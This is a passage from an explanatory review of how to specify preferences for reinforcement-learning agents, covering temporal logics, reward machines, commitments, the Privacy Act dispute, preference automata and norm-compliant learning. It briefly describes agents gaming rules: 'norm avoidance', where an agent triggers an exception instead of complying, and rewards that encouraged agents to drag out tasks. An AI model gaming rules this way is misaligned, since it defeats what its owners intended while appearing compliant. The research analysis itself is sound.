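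However, the product MDP becomes much larger, because it now includes everything on the stack. With four directions, there are 4ⁿ possible stacks after n moves. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also trained agents that could see only the top symbol, which is all an agent needs to retrace a path. These agents learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares, while agents that could see the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze. They also tried an earlier kind of machine that has counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, it can in principle express more than a stack machine can, but for this task it had to store the whole path as one huge number. Of the two agents trained with it, one solved only the smallest maze and the other solved none. On a task closer to the library books, in which the agent had to visit one place as many times as it had earlier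 visited another, the better counter agent did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack.

More expressive languages exist, but specifications written in them are harder to check. *Temporal Logics with Language Parameters* (2019) describes a series of logics, each more expressive than the last, that starts with LTL and adds the power of finite automata, then that of two increasingly powerful kinds of pushdown automata. For the most expressive logic, no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable, so no program can detect every self-contradictory specification an owner might write.

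### Histories that end and histories that don't

Some texts call reward machines less expressive than LTL, even though automata can count days and LTL can't. The reason Shao (2025) gives in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* is that reward machines are equivalent to regular expressions and can't express specifications over an infinite sequence.

When an automaton and a temporal logic read the same kind of history, the automaton can express everything the logic can, and more. This holds for LTLf on finite histories, and for LTL on infinite histories if the automaton has a suitable rule for accepting a history with no last step, such as visiting an accepting state infinitely often. LTL has an advantage only if it reads infinite histories and the automaton reads finite ones.

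The claim is still based on a real limit, because a discounted reward machine gives almost no weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 100 can change the total by at most 0.0003 times the largest reward. In contrast, whether the patrol formula G F p is true depends entirely on the distant future, because no finite number of steps can affect it.

The limit comes from discounting, not from the machine's memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that if the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless run, a reward machine with finite memory can replace any LTL objective while preserving which policies are best. This is consistent with Subramani and colleagues' finding that average rewards can't express some LTL objectives, because they considered rewards without memory and required the whole ranking of policies to match, not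 just the best ones. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines reward machines with ω-regular objectives by giving the machine an extra condition on endless histories. However, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn endless objectives in unrestricted environments.

### What the robot could have done

Some preferences are about what an agent is able to do, whether or not the agent does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their main example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start state. A robot can follow this instruction without ever going back, and can violate it by stepping through a door that locks behind it, even if the robot never has a reason to return.

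LTL can't express this instruction in terms of the robot's movements. Suppose a robot goes from the hall to the study and stays there. In one house the study door locks behind it, and in another it doesn't. If the labels record only where the robot is, both houses produce the same history, and every LTL formula has the same truth value in both. A reward machine that reads those labels also gives the same reward in both.

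Computation tree logic (CTL) can express the instruction because it treats the future as a tree of possible paths. It has a symbol A for "on all paths" and a symbol E for "on at least one path". The formula AG EF start means that at every moment, whatever the robot has done, some path leads back to the start. But CTL can't express some LTL formulas, such as F G ¬q, which means that from some point on, q never happens again.

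Skalse and Abate represent a modal task as a reward R(s, a, τ), where τ is the environment's table of transition probabilities. They proved that in any one environment, some ordinary Markovian reward ranks policies the same way as R. But no single Markovian reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on τ makes no difference.

The first half of the theorem may be enough for some owners. They can walk through the house, note the rooms with no way back, and require G ¬trap. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas learning agents are useful largely because they can work in places nobody has mapped. Their objection is much stronger for a rescue robot entering an unfamiliar building than for a warehouse robot with a complete floor plan.

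They also explain why someone might want a modal task. An agent trained in a simulation may meet slightly different conditions in the real world. Telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger, rather than only the danger itself, leaves a margin for error.

### Shares and chances

Other preferences concern how likely each history is. Suppose a café owner wants a robot to serve each customer within five minutes with a probability of at least 50%, and gives no extra credit for doing better than that. Let p be the probability that the service is fast. If a specification gives every history a score f, the policy's expected score is

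p · f(fast) + (1 − p) · f(slow).

This is linear in p, so it can't jump at 50% and then stay flat. Subramani and colleagues use this kind of case to show a limit of all specifications that score individual histories and average the scores. LTL and reward machines work this way, so neither can express the owner's preference. A specification can express it by applying a threshold after averaging, giving 1 to any policy with p of at least 0.5 and 0 to the rest.

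It is debatable whether a reasonable person would have this preference. It violates the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change which is better. The café owner considers a 60% chance and a 50% chance equally good. Mixing each half and half with a 40% chance gives 50% and 45%, and the owner now prefers the first. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the preferences or the axioms are at fault in such cases. They say that someone who accepts the axioms may see little to gain from specifications that go beyond scoring single histories.

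A preference for equal treatment is harder to dismiss as a mistake. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last cup of tea. Many people would think it fairer for the robot to toss a coin than to give the tea straight to Ann. But there are only two possible histories, one in which Ann gets the tea and one in which Ben does. The coin toss gets the average of the two histories' scores, which can't be higher than both.

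The objective in Skalse and Abate's work that comes closest to equal treatment is MaxMin, which ranks a policy by its lowest expected reward on any of several reward functions. If each person has one reward function and a cup of tea is worth 1, giving it to Ann scores 0 and tossing a coin for it scores 0.5. They proved that a Markovian reward can express MaxMin only when the same reward function gives the lowest expected reward under every policy. More generally, a Markovian reward can combine several others only as a weighted sum. They compare this to the economist Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A reward machine adds memory but still can't express a preference for the coin toss, because its score for the toss is an average of its scores for the two outcomes.

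If the robot makes tea every day, however, it can share the tea out within a single history. A reward machine can track who is behind and by how much, up to some maximum, and reward the robot for serving that person next. These languages can express a preference for equal shares over time but not for equal chances on each occasion, so an owner who wants fairness has to decide which of the two they want.

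Rules against discrimination have a similar problem. A bank may want two loan applicants who differ only in their names to get the same decision. If each application is a separate history, no formula about one history can compare the two. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty, meaning a property of a set of histories.

### Does enough memory make everything Markovian?

A sceptic might reply that most of these failures come from a poor description of the state. If the state includes everything that has happened so far, any reward that depends on the history depends only on the state, so it is Markovian by definition.

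The sceptic is right about preferences over single histories, which often require very little memory. One extra bit is enough for the knock and for an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), where an agent should serve food only with clean hands.

Expressing risk aversion requires remembering a number, the running total of reward, rather than a single bit. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They proved that no Markovian reward can express a standard risk-averse utility function over an agent's total reward, at least when the discount factor γ is 0.5 or more. But in a task that ends, a designer can add the running total to the state and give only its square root as a reward at the end. The safe option is then worth about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7 on average. *Policy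 Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports this approach by proving that an agent that can see its running total can match any history-dependent policy's probabilities for states and totals without remembering anything else.

Storing the whole history requires far more states. A robot with four actions can produce 4²⁰ different sequences of actions in 20 steps, which is about a trillion, and it never returns to an earlier state. It therefore can't apply what it learns in one state to another unless it has some way of knowing which differences to ignore. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that agents can reasonably be expected to learn from rewards that depend on the history in arbitrary ways. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also notes that the number of histories grows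 exponentially, but finds that one extra number per objective is enough for an agent that serves several objectives with different discount rates.

A single number can also encode an entire history. Subramani and colleagues show that a designer can choose rewards so that every history has a different discounted total, which makes any score for histories a function of that total. But this only works if the agent can distinguish totals that are arbitrarily close together, which no real computer can do. The agents with counters in the maze had a similar problem when they stored their path as a number.

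So the designer has to choose which summary of the history to keep, and an automaton specifies that summary. These languages are therefore still useful under the sceptic's proposal.

Another option is to let a neural network learn what to remember. Varricchione and colleagues tried this on a task in which an agent touches eight numbered balls and then has to repeat their pattern of odd and even numbers in reverse. On the larger of two maps, the agent with a stack machine learned to complete the task consistently. An agent with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next, didn't learn it in the time allowed. This is only one task, and it suits a stack perfectly, but it shows that learning a task can be much harder when the agent also has to learn what to remember.

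Extra memory doesn't help express preferences about options and chances, because the history doesn't contain the necessary facts. A complete record of events doesn't show whether the door would have opened again after the robot walked into the study, or how likely Ben was to get the last cup of tea when Ann got it.

Sometimes the designer can put these facts into the history as events. The robot could try the door handle before letting the door close, or toss the coin where a sensor can see it. The designer can then replace a preference about chances with one about procedure, using the formula ¬serve W toss (no serving before the toss) and rules that give the tea to Ann on heads and to Ben on tails. The formula would also be true if the robot used a coin that always lands on heads, so somebody still has to check that the coin is fair.

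## Can they handle promises, broken duties and conflicting wishes?

Under the formula for the household robot's promise of tea, G(promise → F deliver), the robot either delivers the tea eventually or has failed. The formula leaves out that most promises have a deadline, that the other person can cancel them, and that whoever breaks one can often make up for it.

### A promise in stages

Software engineers who design systems of interacting programs have a standard way of describing promises. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) writes a commitment as C(x, y, r, u), meaning that debtor x commits to creditor y to bring about u if r becomes true. The parties can create a commitment, release the debtor from it, cancel it, delegate it or assign it to someone else. Here the robot is the debtor, the person in the study is the creditor and u is the tea.

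LTL has no symbols for debtors and creditors, but a designer can express most of a commitment one clause at a time. This requires three more propositions: *dinner* is true when dinner starts, *release* when the person tells the robot not to bother, and *apologise* when the robot apologises.

| Stage | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Made | G(promise → F deliver) | Every promise needs a delivery |
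| Due | G(promise → (¬dinner U deliver)) | The tea has to come by the start of dinner |
| Released | G(promise → (¬dinner U (deliver ∨ release))) | The person can call the promise off |
| Repaired | G(promise → (¬dinner U (deliver ∨ release ∨ (dinner ∧ F apologise)))) | If dinner starts first, a later apology is enough |

On an endless history, only a deadline gives a breach a definite moment. If *settled* is short for deliver ∨ release, the formula for a broken promise is

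F(promise ∧ (¬settled U (dinner ∧ ¬settled))).

Under the "due" and "released" formulas, a breach puts the automaton in a failed state that it never leaves, whether or not the robot apologises afterwards. The repair clause removes that state. The automaton instead tracks whether the robot owes tea and whether it owes an apology, which makes four memory states.

If an owner doesn't consider the promise broken when the battery dies before dinner, they could use the weak until operator instead: ¬dinner W deliver.

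The release clause depends heavily on how *release* is labelled, because if it also becomes true when the robot backs out, the robot can free itself from any promise. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives commitments nine possible statuses, with separate ones for cancelled, released and violated. It also treats a report of finished work only as evidence, and counts the commitment as fulfilled only once the party who delegated the work has verified it. Likewise, *deliver* shouldn't become true just because the robot reports that it brought the tea.

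Some promises are conditional. In an example from *Tosca* (2017), a merchant quotes a price, the customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to ship the goods. If the customer doesn't pay, the commitment expires. If the customer pays and the merchant doesn't ship the goods, the merchant has violated the commitment, although the customer ends up without the goods in both cases.

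The merchant example also matches each payment to its quote by an order number. Ordinary LTL can't match them for an unlimited number of orders, because each order would need its own propositions. Even with a single customer, G(promise → F deliver) lets one cup of tea settle two promises. The formula also doesn't identify who is at fault. If somebody locks the kitchen and the tea never comes, the formula is false. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) deals with this by placing temporal rules inside commitments, so every rule has a debtor who is liable for breaking it.

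Repairs can fail as well. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) recursively defines a broken obligation as compensated if every obligation meant to make up for it is either not violated or itself compensated. A robot that forgets to apologise for a broken obligation could then make up for it by sending flowers. A stricter version requires that none of the compensating obligations be violated, so the flowers would not compensate for the original breach. In LTL, each extra round of repair needs another nested clause.

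### The Privacy Act dispute

Under the "repaired" formula, a robot that breaks a promise and apologises does as well as one that keeps it. Rules that allow for repair also led to a dispute about whether LTL is suitable for laws and social norms at all.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that it might not be. He invented a short Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

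1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Governatori says the company has broken the law. Destroying the personal information excuses the company for collecting it but doesn't mean it had permission to, so section 3 still prohibits collecting the medical information. He put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and they all agreed. His full classification follows.

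| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| There is a court order | Compliant |
| No court order, and the company collects nothing | Compliant |
| No court order, and the company collects personal information but destroys it unread | Weakly compliant |
| No court order, and the company collects personal information and doesn't destroy it | Not compliant |
| No court order, and the company collects medical information | Not compliant, whatever else it does |

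LTL has difficulty with broken rules because a rule can stay in force even when someone breaks it. If G ¬collect stands for the prohibition, collecting something makes the formula false. A designer might then set the repair to trigger when G ¬collect and collect are both true, but they can never both be true.

Governatori therefore defined a new operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. He wrote prohibitions with G and permissions with F. This has some logic to it, since F φ means ¬G ¬φ, and philosophers often define a permission as the absence of an obligation to do the opposite. The Act became four formulas:

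- ¬court → (¬collect ⊗ destroy)
- court → F collect
- G ¬collect → G ¬medical
- F collect → F medical

The guilty company satisfies all four formulas. The first is true because the company destroyed the personal information. The second is automatically true because there was no court order. The third is true because it restricts only companies that never collect personal information, and this one did. The fourth is true because the company collected both kinds of information. The paradox is that the company is compliant under the formulas but not according to the lawyers.

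Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". Under Governatori's second formula, a company with a court order has to collect the information at some point, which no court order of this kind requires. They sorted the histories using ordinary LTL instead:

| Kind of history | Formula |
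|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(court ∨ (¬collect ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬court ∧ collect) ∧ G((¬court ∧ collect) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬court → ¬medical) |
| Violating | F(¬court ∧ (medical ∨ (collect ∧ ¬F destroy))) |

Every history satisfies exactly one of these. A single formula for all the histories that are at least weakly compliant is

G(¬court → (¬medical ∧ (collect → F destroy))).

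It is false for the guilty company at the step where it collects the medical information, which is the right answer.

I think Alechina and colleagues are clearly right about whether LTL can separate legal histories from illegal ones.

 

Governatori had already conceded that his paradox shows only that one way of writing the Act fails. He also expected a reply of this kind and called it useless, because a human has to work out which histories break the law before anyone can write the formulas. He is partly right, because the formulas are harder to amend than the Act. Section 3 refers to whatever section 1 permits, so if lawmakers also allowed collection with the person's consent, they would need to change only section 1. In the formulas, they would have to replace *court* with *court ∨ consent* everywhere, which is easy for three sections but much harder for a long statute whose exceptions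 have exceptions. Still, the formulas aren't useless once written, because a program can check any new plan against them.

His other worry was that LTL has no good way to write permissions. LTL doesn't need one to sort histories, because nobody can violate a permission. A permission only narrows a prohibition, and the condition ¬court already does that.

Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the information, and that "unread until destroyed" would be a better condition than "destroyed". LTL can express both the time limit and the better condition. Governatori points out that his paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, so switching to a logic designed for duties wouldn't necessarily avoid it.

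Researchers now mostly use LTL to describe breaches of duties rather than the duties themselves. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats it as well known that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation, but uses LTL formulas to specify when an agent has violated one.

Only the part of the objection about degrees survives. A single formula can't rank no breach, a repaired breach and an unrepaired one, just as it can't rank hot tea, cold tea and no tea. That takes several formulas and a ranking of them.

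### Ranking histories

A preference automaton combines the formulas and the ranking in one machine. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) defines it as a finite automaton in which every memory state has a rank, instead of being accepting or not. The automaton runs on two histories, and the ranks of the states where they end are compared. Because the ranks are only partially ordered, the histories can be equally good, one can be better than the other, or they can be incomparable.

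Their example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. It has a limited battery, it can't pollinate in the rain, and it has to stay still when it meets a bird, so it may not finish the job. Its supervisor has four goals in mind:

- p₁: pollinate tulips first, then at least one other type of flower
- p₂: pollinate two types, starting with daisies or orchids
- p₃: pollinate only tulips
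- p₄: pollinate nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids

The supervisor likes p₁ best and p₄ least, and p₂ and p₃ are incomparable. The automaton only has to record which flower type came first and whether another followed. A bee that pollinates tulips and then daisies ends at p₁, while one that pollinates daisies and then tulips ends at p₂.

Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If p₂ and p₃ were equally good, any small improvement to p₃ would make it better than p₂. Someone who can't decide between two types of flowers and the right flowers might still be undecided after a small improvement. A numerical reward can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or in order. Rahmani and Fu note that most methods for training agents on human feedback share this limitation. (Their own main aim is to learn preference automata from people's comparisons.)

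An automaton for the Privacy Act needs four memory states. It starts in *clean* and moves to *unrepaired* if the company collects personal information without a court order. Destroying the information moves it to *repaired*, and another illegal collection returns it to *unrepaired*. Collecting medical information without a court order moves it to *illegal*, which it never leaves. *Clean* ranks highest, *repaired* is in the middle, and *unrepaired* and *illegal* share the lowest rank, which matches the lawyers' verdicts. The Act doesn't specify whether *unrepaired* or *illegal* is worse, so a designer could instead give them separate, incomparable ranks.

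The promised tea works the same way. A kept promise ranks above a broken one with an apology, which ranks above a broken one without an apology. The owner still has to decide where to rank a released promise. Some people would rank it equal to a kept promise, and others might find the two incomparable.

Two people can also rank the same memory states differently. In *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (Probine, Kulkarni and Topcu, 2025), two players share an automaton but keep their rankings private. They look for a pair of strategies that neither would want to change alone. Such a pair doesn't always exist. In one small game, each player wants the other to end it, and whatever strategies they choose, one of them can do better by switching. Writing down both rankings makes such a conflict precise without resolving it.

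Ranks also don't measure how much better one history is than another. Suppose one plan certainly ends in a repaired breach, and another has a 90% chance of no breach and a 10% chance of an unrepaired one. The ranking of the three outcomes doesn't determine which plan is better, so the owner also needs to give each outcome a numerical value.

### Scores and weights

Formulas in signal temporal logic (STL) describe measured quantities, such as distances. Each history gets a score that is positive if it satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The score of "and" is the smaller of its parts' scores, and the score of "or" is the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) uses weighted STL, which multiplies each part's score by a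 positive weight before taking the smallest or largest.

For example, suppose the robot should always stay at least 1 metre from a vase and eventually get within 1 metre of the desk. Here are the scores of two routes, each measured at three moments.

| | Direct route | Careful route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the vase (m) | 4, 1.2, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Distance from the desk (m) | 5, 2, 0.1 | 5, 3, 0.9 |
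| Vase score: smallest value of distance − 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Desk score: largest value of 1 − distance | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total with equal weights of 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total with a weight of 5 on the desk | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The direct route wins when the weights are equal, but the careful route wins when the desk has a weight of 5, even though that route ends farther from the desk. Each part's score is multiplied by its weight, and the total is the smaller result. When both scores are positive, a larger weight therefore makes a part matter less, so reading the weights as priorities can be misleading.

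Positive weights never change the sign of a score, so a history that satisfies the formula always scores higher than one that violates it, whatever preferences the weights are based on. Karagulle and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the method never ranks unsafe behaviour above safe behaviour. But the guarantee holds only if "safe" means satisfying the whole formula, including the task. With equal weights, a robot that stays well away from the vase but stops 3 metres from the desk scores −2. One that passes 0.3 metres from the vase and reaches the desk scores −0.7, so it ranks higher.

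They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions and then a third, while avoiding an unsafe one. They generated ten routes from random weights, paired them up, and chose a preferred route in each of the five pairs. Then they reversed one of the choices, and finally all five. The method produced a different route for each set of choices, so it responds to small changes in preferences.

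The other test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and the share of laps completed. The method learned weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races, then used data from the whole 2025 race to predict the order of the cars. The table shows the percentage of car pairs that the method ordered correctly, compared with the average for weights picked by random search.

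| Cars included | Method | Training races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random search | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| Finishers only | Karagulle and colleagues | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars | Random search | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| All cars | Karagulle and colleagues | 85.3 | 85.3 |

The new method fits the training races better, but on the new race it beats random search only when the data include cars that didn't finish. The choice of formula mattered more than the choice of method. Without the lap-time clause, accuracy for all cars rose to 90.2% on the training races and fell to 64.7% on the 2025 race. Neither experiment used human judgements. Race results record who was fastest rather than what anybody prefers, so there is still little evidence that weighted STL captures people's wishes.

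### When the robot can't satisfy every wish

When every available plan breaks some rule, minimum-violation planning looks for the plan that breaks the rules least, giving priority to the more important ones. In the strictest version, called lexicographic, the planner compares plans on the most important rule and considers the next rule only to break ties. Suppose the person in the study has put up a "do not disturb" sign, and the robot has promised tea before dinner. If the sign has priority, the robot breaks its promise. If the promise has priority, the robot goes in, but it chooses the plan that disturbs the person least.

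Researchers have trained agents on such priorities using restraining bolts, named after the devices that keep robots obedient in Star Wars. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique, in which an authority imposes a set of LTLf formulas on a learning agent, and the agent earns a reward for satisfying each one. The agent also earns rewards for complying with rules that don't currently apply to it, so it has a reason to drag out the task. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) replaces the rewards with penalties for violations.

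Penalties also suit contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty. These don't always excuse the original breach. For example, "If you do walk in without knocking, at least be quiet" doesn't make it acceptable to skip the knock. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) found that its method had a problem with such duties and suggested graded penalties. If each rule has a separate penalty, an agent that has already broken one rule still has a reason to follow the next.

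AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) explains that penalty sizes used to be chosen by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's 2025 method calculates them from a strict ranking of the rules. They tested it on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The merchant's most important rule was to reach the market before sunset, and the next was to avoid areas with bandits. With only the bandit rule, the merchant circled near home until time ran out, because every route to the market passed through a dangerous area. With both rules, it crossed one dangerous area to reach the market and avoided another, even though crossing the second would have brought in more goods.

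In another test, the merchant had to hand over its goods if bandits attacked. It did so in the area it couldn't avoid and still stayed out of the other. A third test banned cutting wood but, after 15 steps, permitted it whenever the merchant had none. The designers wrote this permission as a reward of 88.1 that exactly cancels the penalty for cutting wood. This avoids the mistake in the Privacy Act formulas, because the merchant may use the permission but doesn't have to.

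Even on a small map, the calculation for the two rules about the market and the bandits took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

Strict priorities also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose most important rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of collision, so the car never leaves the garage. They relax the order by giving each rule a weight of b raised to the power of its priority, and a larger b brings the result closer to a strict order.

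Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A breaks the top rule in 1% of runs and a lesser rule in 5%, while policy B breaks the top rule in 0.9% and the lesser rule in 80%. Under a strict order, B ranks higher because it breaks the top rule less often. If the rules instead have weights of b² and b, A's average penalty is 0.75b lower than B's for the lesser rule and 0.001b² higher for the top one. A therefore ranks higher whenever b is below 750, and they used b = 10.

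Experiments in the arcade game Pac-Man tested this. Players normally earn points by eating ghosts, and agents without any rules ate about 3.7 per game. Agents with a rule against eating ghosts ate fewer than 0.01 per game, and their average score fell from about 1,500 to between 839 and 869. A second, more important rule then conflicted with the first by requiring agents to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, broke the new rule in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts on average, close to the one the rule requires. Agents trained with DQN, another standard algorithm, broke it in 41% of games and won 18%. So whether an agent handles a conflict well depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rules. With an added duty to pause for a turn after eating a ghost, the DQN agents always paused.

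### Keeping the rules apart from the task

All of these methods turn rules into numbers that an agent can trade off against its task. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) instead has the agent maximize its reward only among policies that satisfy a rule. The motivating example is a home care robot that could finish sooner by doing its jobs in an unusual order. People expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days.

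The rules are written in a probabilistic version of CTL, the logic of branching futures. A rule can require at least an 85% probability that the robot reaches its goal without first entering a hazard. Averaging scores over histories can't express such a threshold. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule. In each state, it discards the actions that would make the probability too low and switches to the best remaining action if that increases the reward. It repeats this until the policy stops changing.

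Makarova and Abbas proved that the policy their algorithm returns satisfies the rule and that no allowed change in a single state would improve it, though a better policy may exist if reaching it takes several changes at once. They tested the algorithm on two environments, with four and six states. In the smaller one, it found the best policy. In the larger one, with a rule about reaching a target, it stopped at a policy worth 26.0 when the best was worth 78.7. Adding random choices helped, but with the rule about the hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. The tests didn't include anything like the order of breakfast and medication.

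A system that follows rules also has to determine which ones apply in a given situation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses advisers that represent different stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer. The advisers argue for and against applying a rule, and a reasoning program works out which arguments win. The learning agent then receives a judgement on whether it broke a rule that was in force. Alcaraz tested the system on simulated taxis and tracked their rewards and rule violations during training.

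While developing it, he identified a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the rules, for example by bringing about an exception instead of complying. The promise of tea has the same weakness, because a robot can satisfy ¬dinner U (deliver ∨ release) by pestering the person in the study until they tell it not to bother.

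## How does an agent learn to act on such a specification, and what can be guaranteed?

Once an owner has settled on a formula, software translates it into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the environment to form the product MDP, and gives the agent a reward when the automaton accepts. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the agent on that reward.

### Learning the order wish

Suppose a robot in a very small kitchen is given the order wish, ¬bowl U plate. The environment's state records only whether the robot is holding nothing, a plate or a bowl. The robot can fetch a dish, return it to the cupboard or put it on the table. To keep the state small, *plate* and *bowl* are true here only at the step in which the robot puts that dish on the table.

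In the product MDP, each state is a pair (s, u) of an environment state and a memory state. An action leads to the next environment state s′ with its usual probability, and the label of that step determines the next memory state. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that a program can update the two parts separately while the agent acts, so nobody has to build the product in advance. The product here has nine pairs, but the robot only makes choices in the three that contain *waiting*, because the task ends at *done* or *failed*.

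The robot gets a reward of 1 for moving from *waiting* to *done* and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores a value q for each action in each state. This value estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After each step, the algorithm moves q towards

r + γ · (the highest q in the next state).

Suppose every value starts at 0 and the algorithm moves q all the way to its target each time, which works when nothing is random. On its first attempt, the robot fetches a bowl and puts it on the table. It earns nothing, so every value stays at 0. On the second, it fetches a plate and puts it on the table, and the value of putting the plate there becomes 1. On the third, the value of fetching the plate becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The values eventually settle as follows.

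| Holding | Action | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fetch a plate | Holding a plate | 0.9 |
| Nothing | Fetch a bowl | Holding a bowl | 0.729 |
| Plate | Put it on the table | *Done* | 1 |
| Plate | Return it | Holding nothing | 0.81 |
| Bowl | Put it on the table | *Failed* | 0 |
| Bowl | Return it | Holding nothing | 0.81 |

The robot therefore fetches the plate first. Fetching the bowl is still worth 0.729 because the robot can return it, which only delays the reward by two steps.

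The agent's learned values are guaranteed to converge to the correct ones only if it keeps trying every action in every state and a table can hold all the values. Larger environments need a neural network instead, and Camacho and colleagues note that the values may then never converge.

### One experience for every memory state

Suppose the owner wants both dishes on the table, plate first. The reward machine now needs another memory state, *half-laid*, for when the plate is down and the bowl isn't. It gives the reward of 1 when the agent puts down the bowl from this state.

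On its first attempt, the robot put the bowl down while the machine was in *waiting*, and it failed. Given the machine's definition, a program can also calculate the reward for the same action in *half-laid*, where it would have completed the task. The robot can therefore learn the last step of the correct plan from this failed attempt.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this method together with reward machines. The agent keeps a separate set of values qᵢ for each memory state uᵢ. After every step (s, a, s′), it updates all of them at once, moving qᵢ(s, a) towards

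rᵢ + γ · (the highest qⱼ in s′),

where rᵢ and uⱼ are the reward and the next memory state that the machine would have produced from uᵢ. If a table can hold the values, the method still converges to the best policy.

The method's benefit depends on what the state records. If the kitchen's state included the dishes on the table, an experience with a bare table would be useless for *half-laid*, because a table cannot be both bare and half-laid.

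### Rewards along the way

An agent rewarded only for completing a task learns nothing until it succeeds by chance. If the task requires one particular sequence of ten actions, with four to choose from at each step, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

One remedy is potential-based shaping, which gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward. Nearly all of these terms cancel in the total reward over a whole history, so the set of best policies doesn't change.

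Camacho and colleagues compute the potentials automatically from the reward machine, as if the agent could choose the labels. For the original order wish, the agent could move straight from *waiting* to *done*, so *waiting* has value 1. *Done* and *failed* have value 0 because nothing follows them. Each state's potential is the negative of its value. With γ = 0.9, the robot gets an extra 0.1 for every step it stays in *waiting* and an extra 1 for leaving it, even if it moves to *failed*.

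| What the robot does | Original total | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches a plate and puts it on the table | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 |
| Fetches a bowl and puts it on the table | 0 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 |
| Never puts anything on the table | 0 | 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 |

Shaping raises every history's total reward by exactly 1, so the histories stay in the same order even though the robot is rewarded for failing. In Camacho and colleagues' tests, shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but didn't help in a continuous environment where the agent used a neural network.

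Frequent rewards can also make learning harder, even when they don't change which policy is best. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find and remember an invisible path. Five types of neural network with memory succeeded 14–20% of the time when the only reward came at the end. A small extra reward for each step forward along the path raised the success rate to 26–75%. An equally frequent reward for stepping back onto familiar squares lowered it to 2–7%, although the best policy stayed the same.

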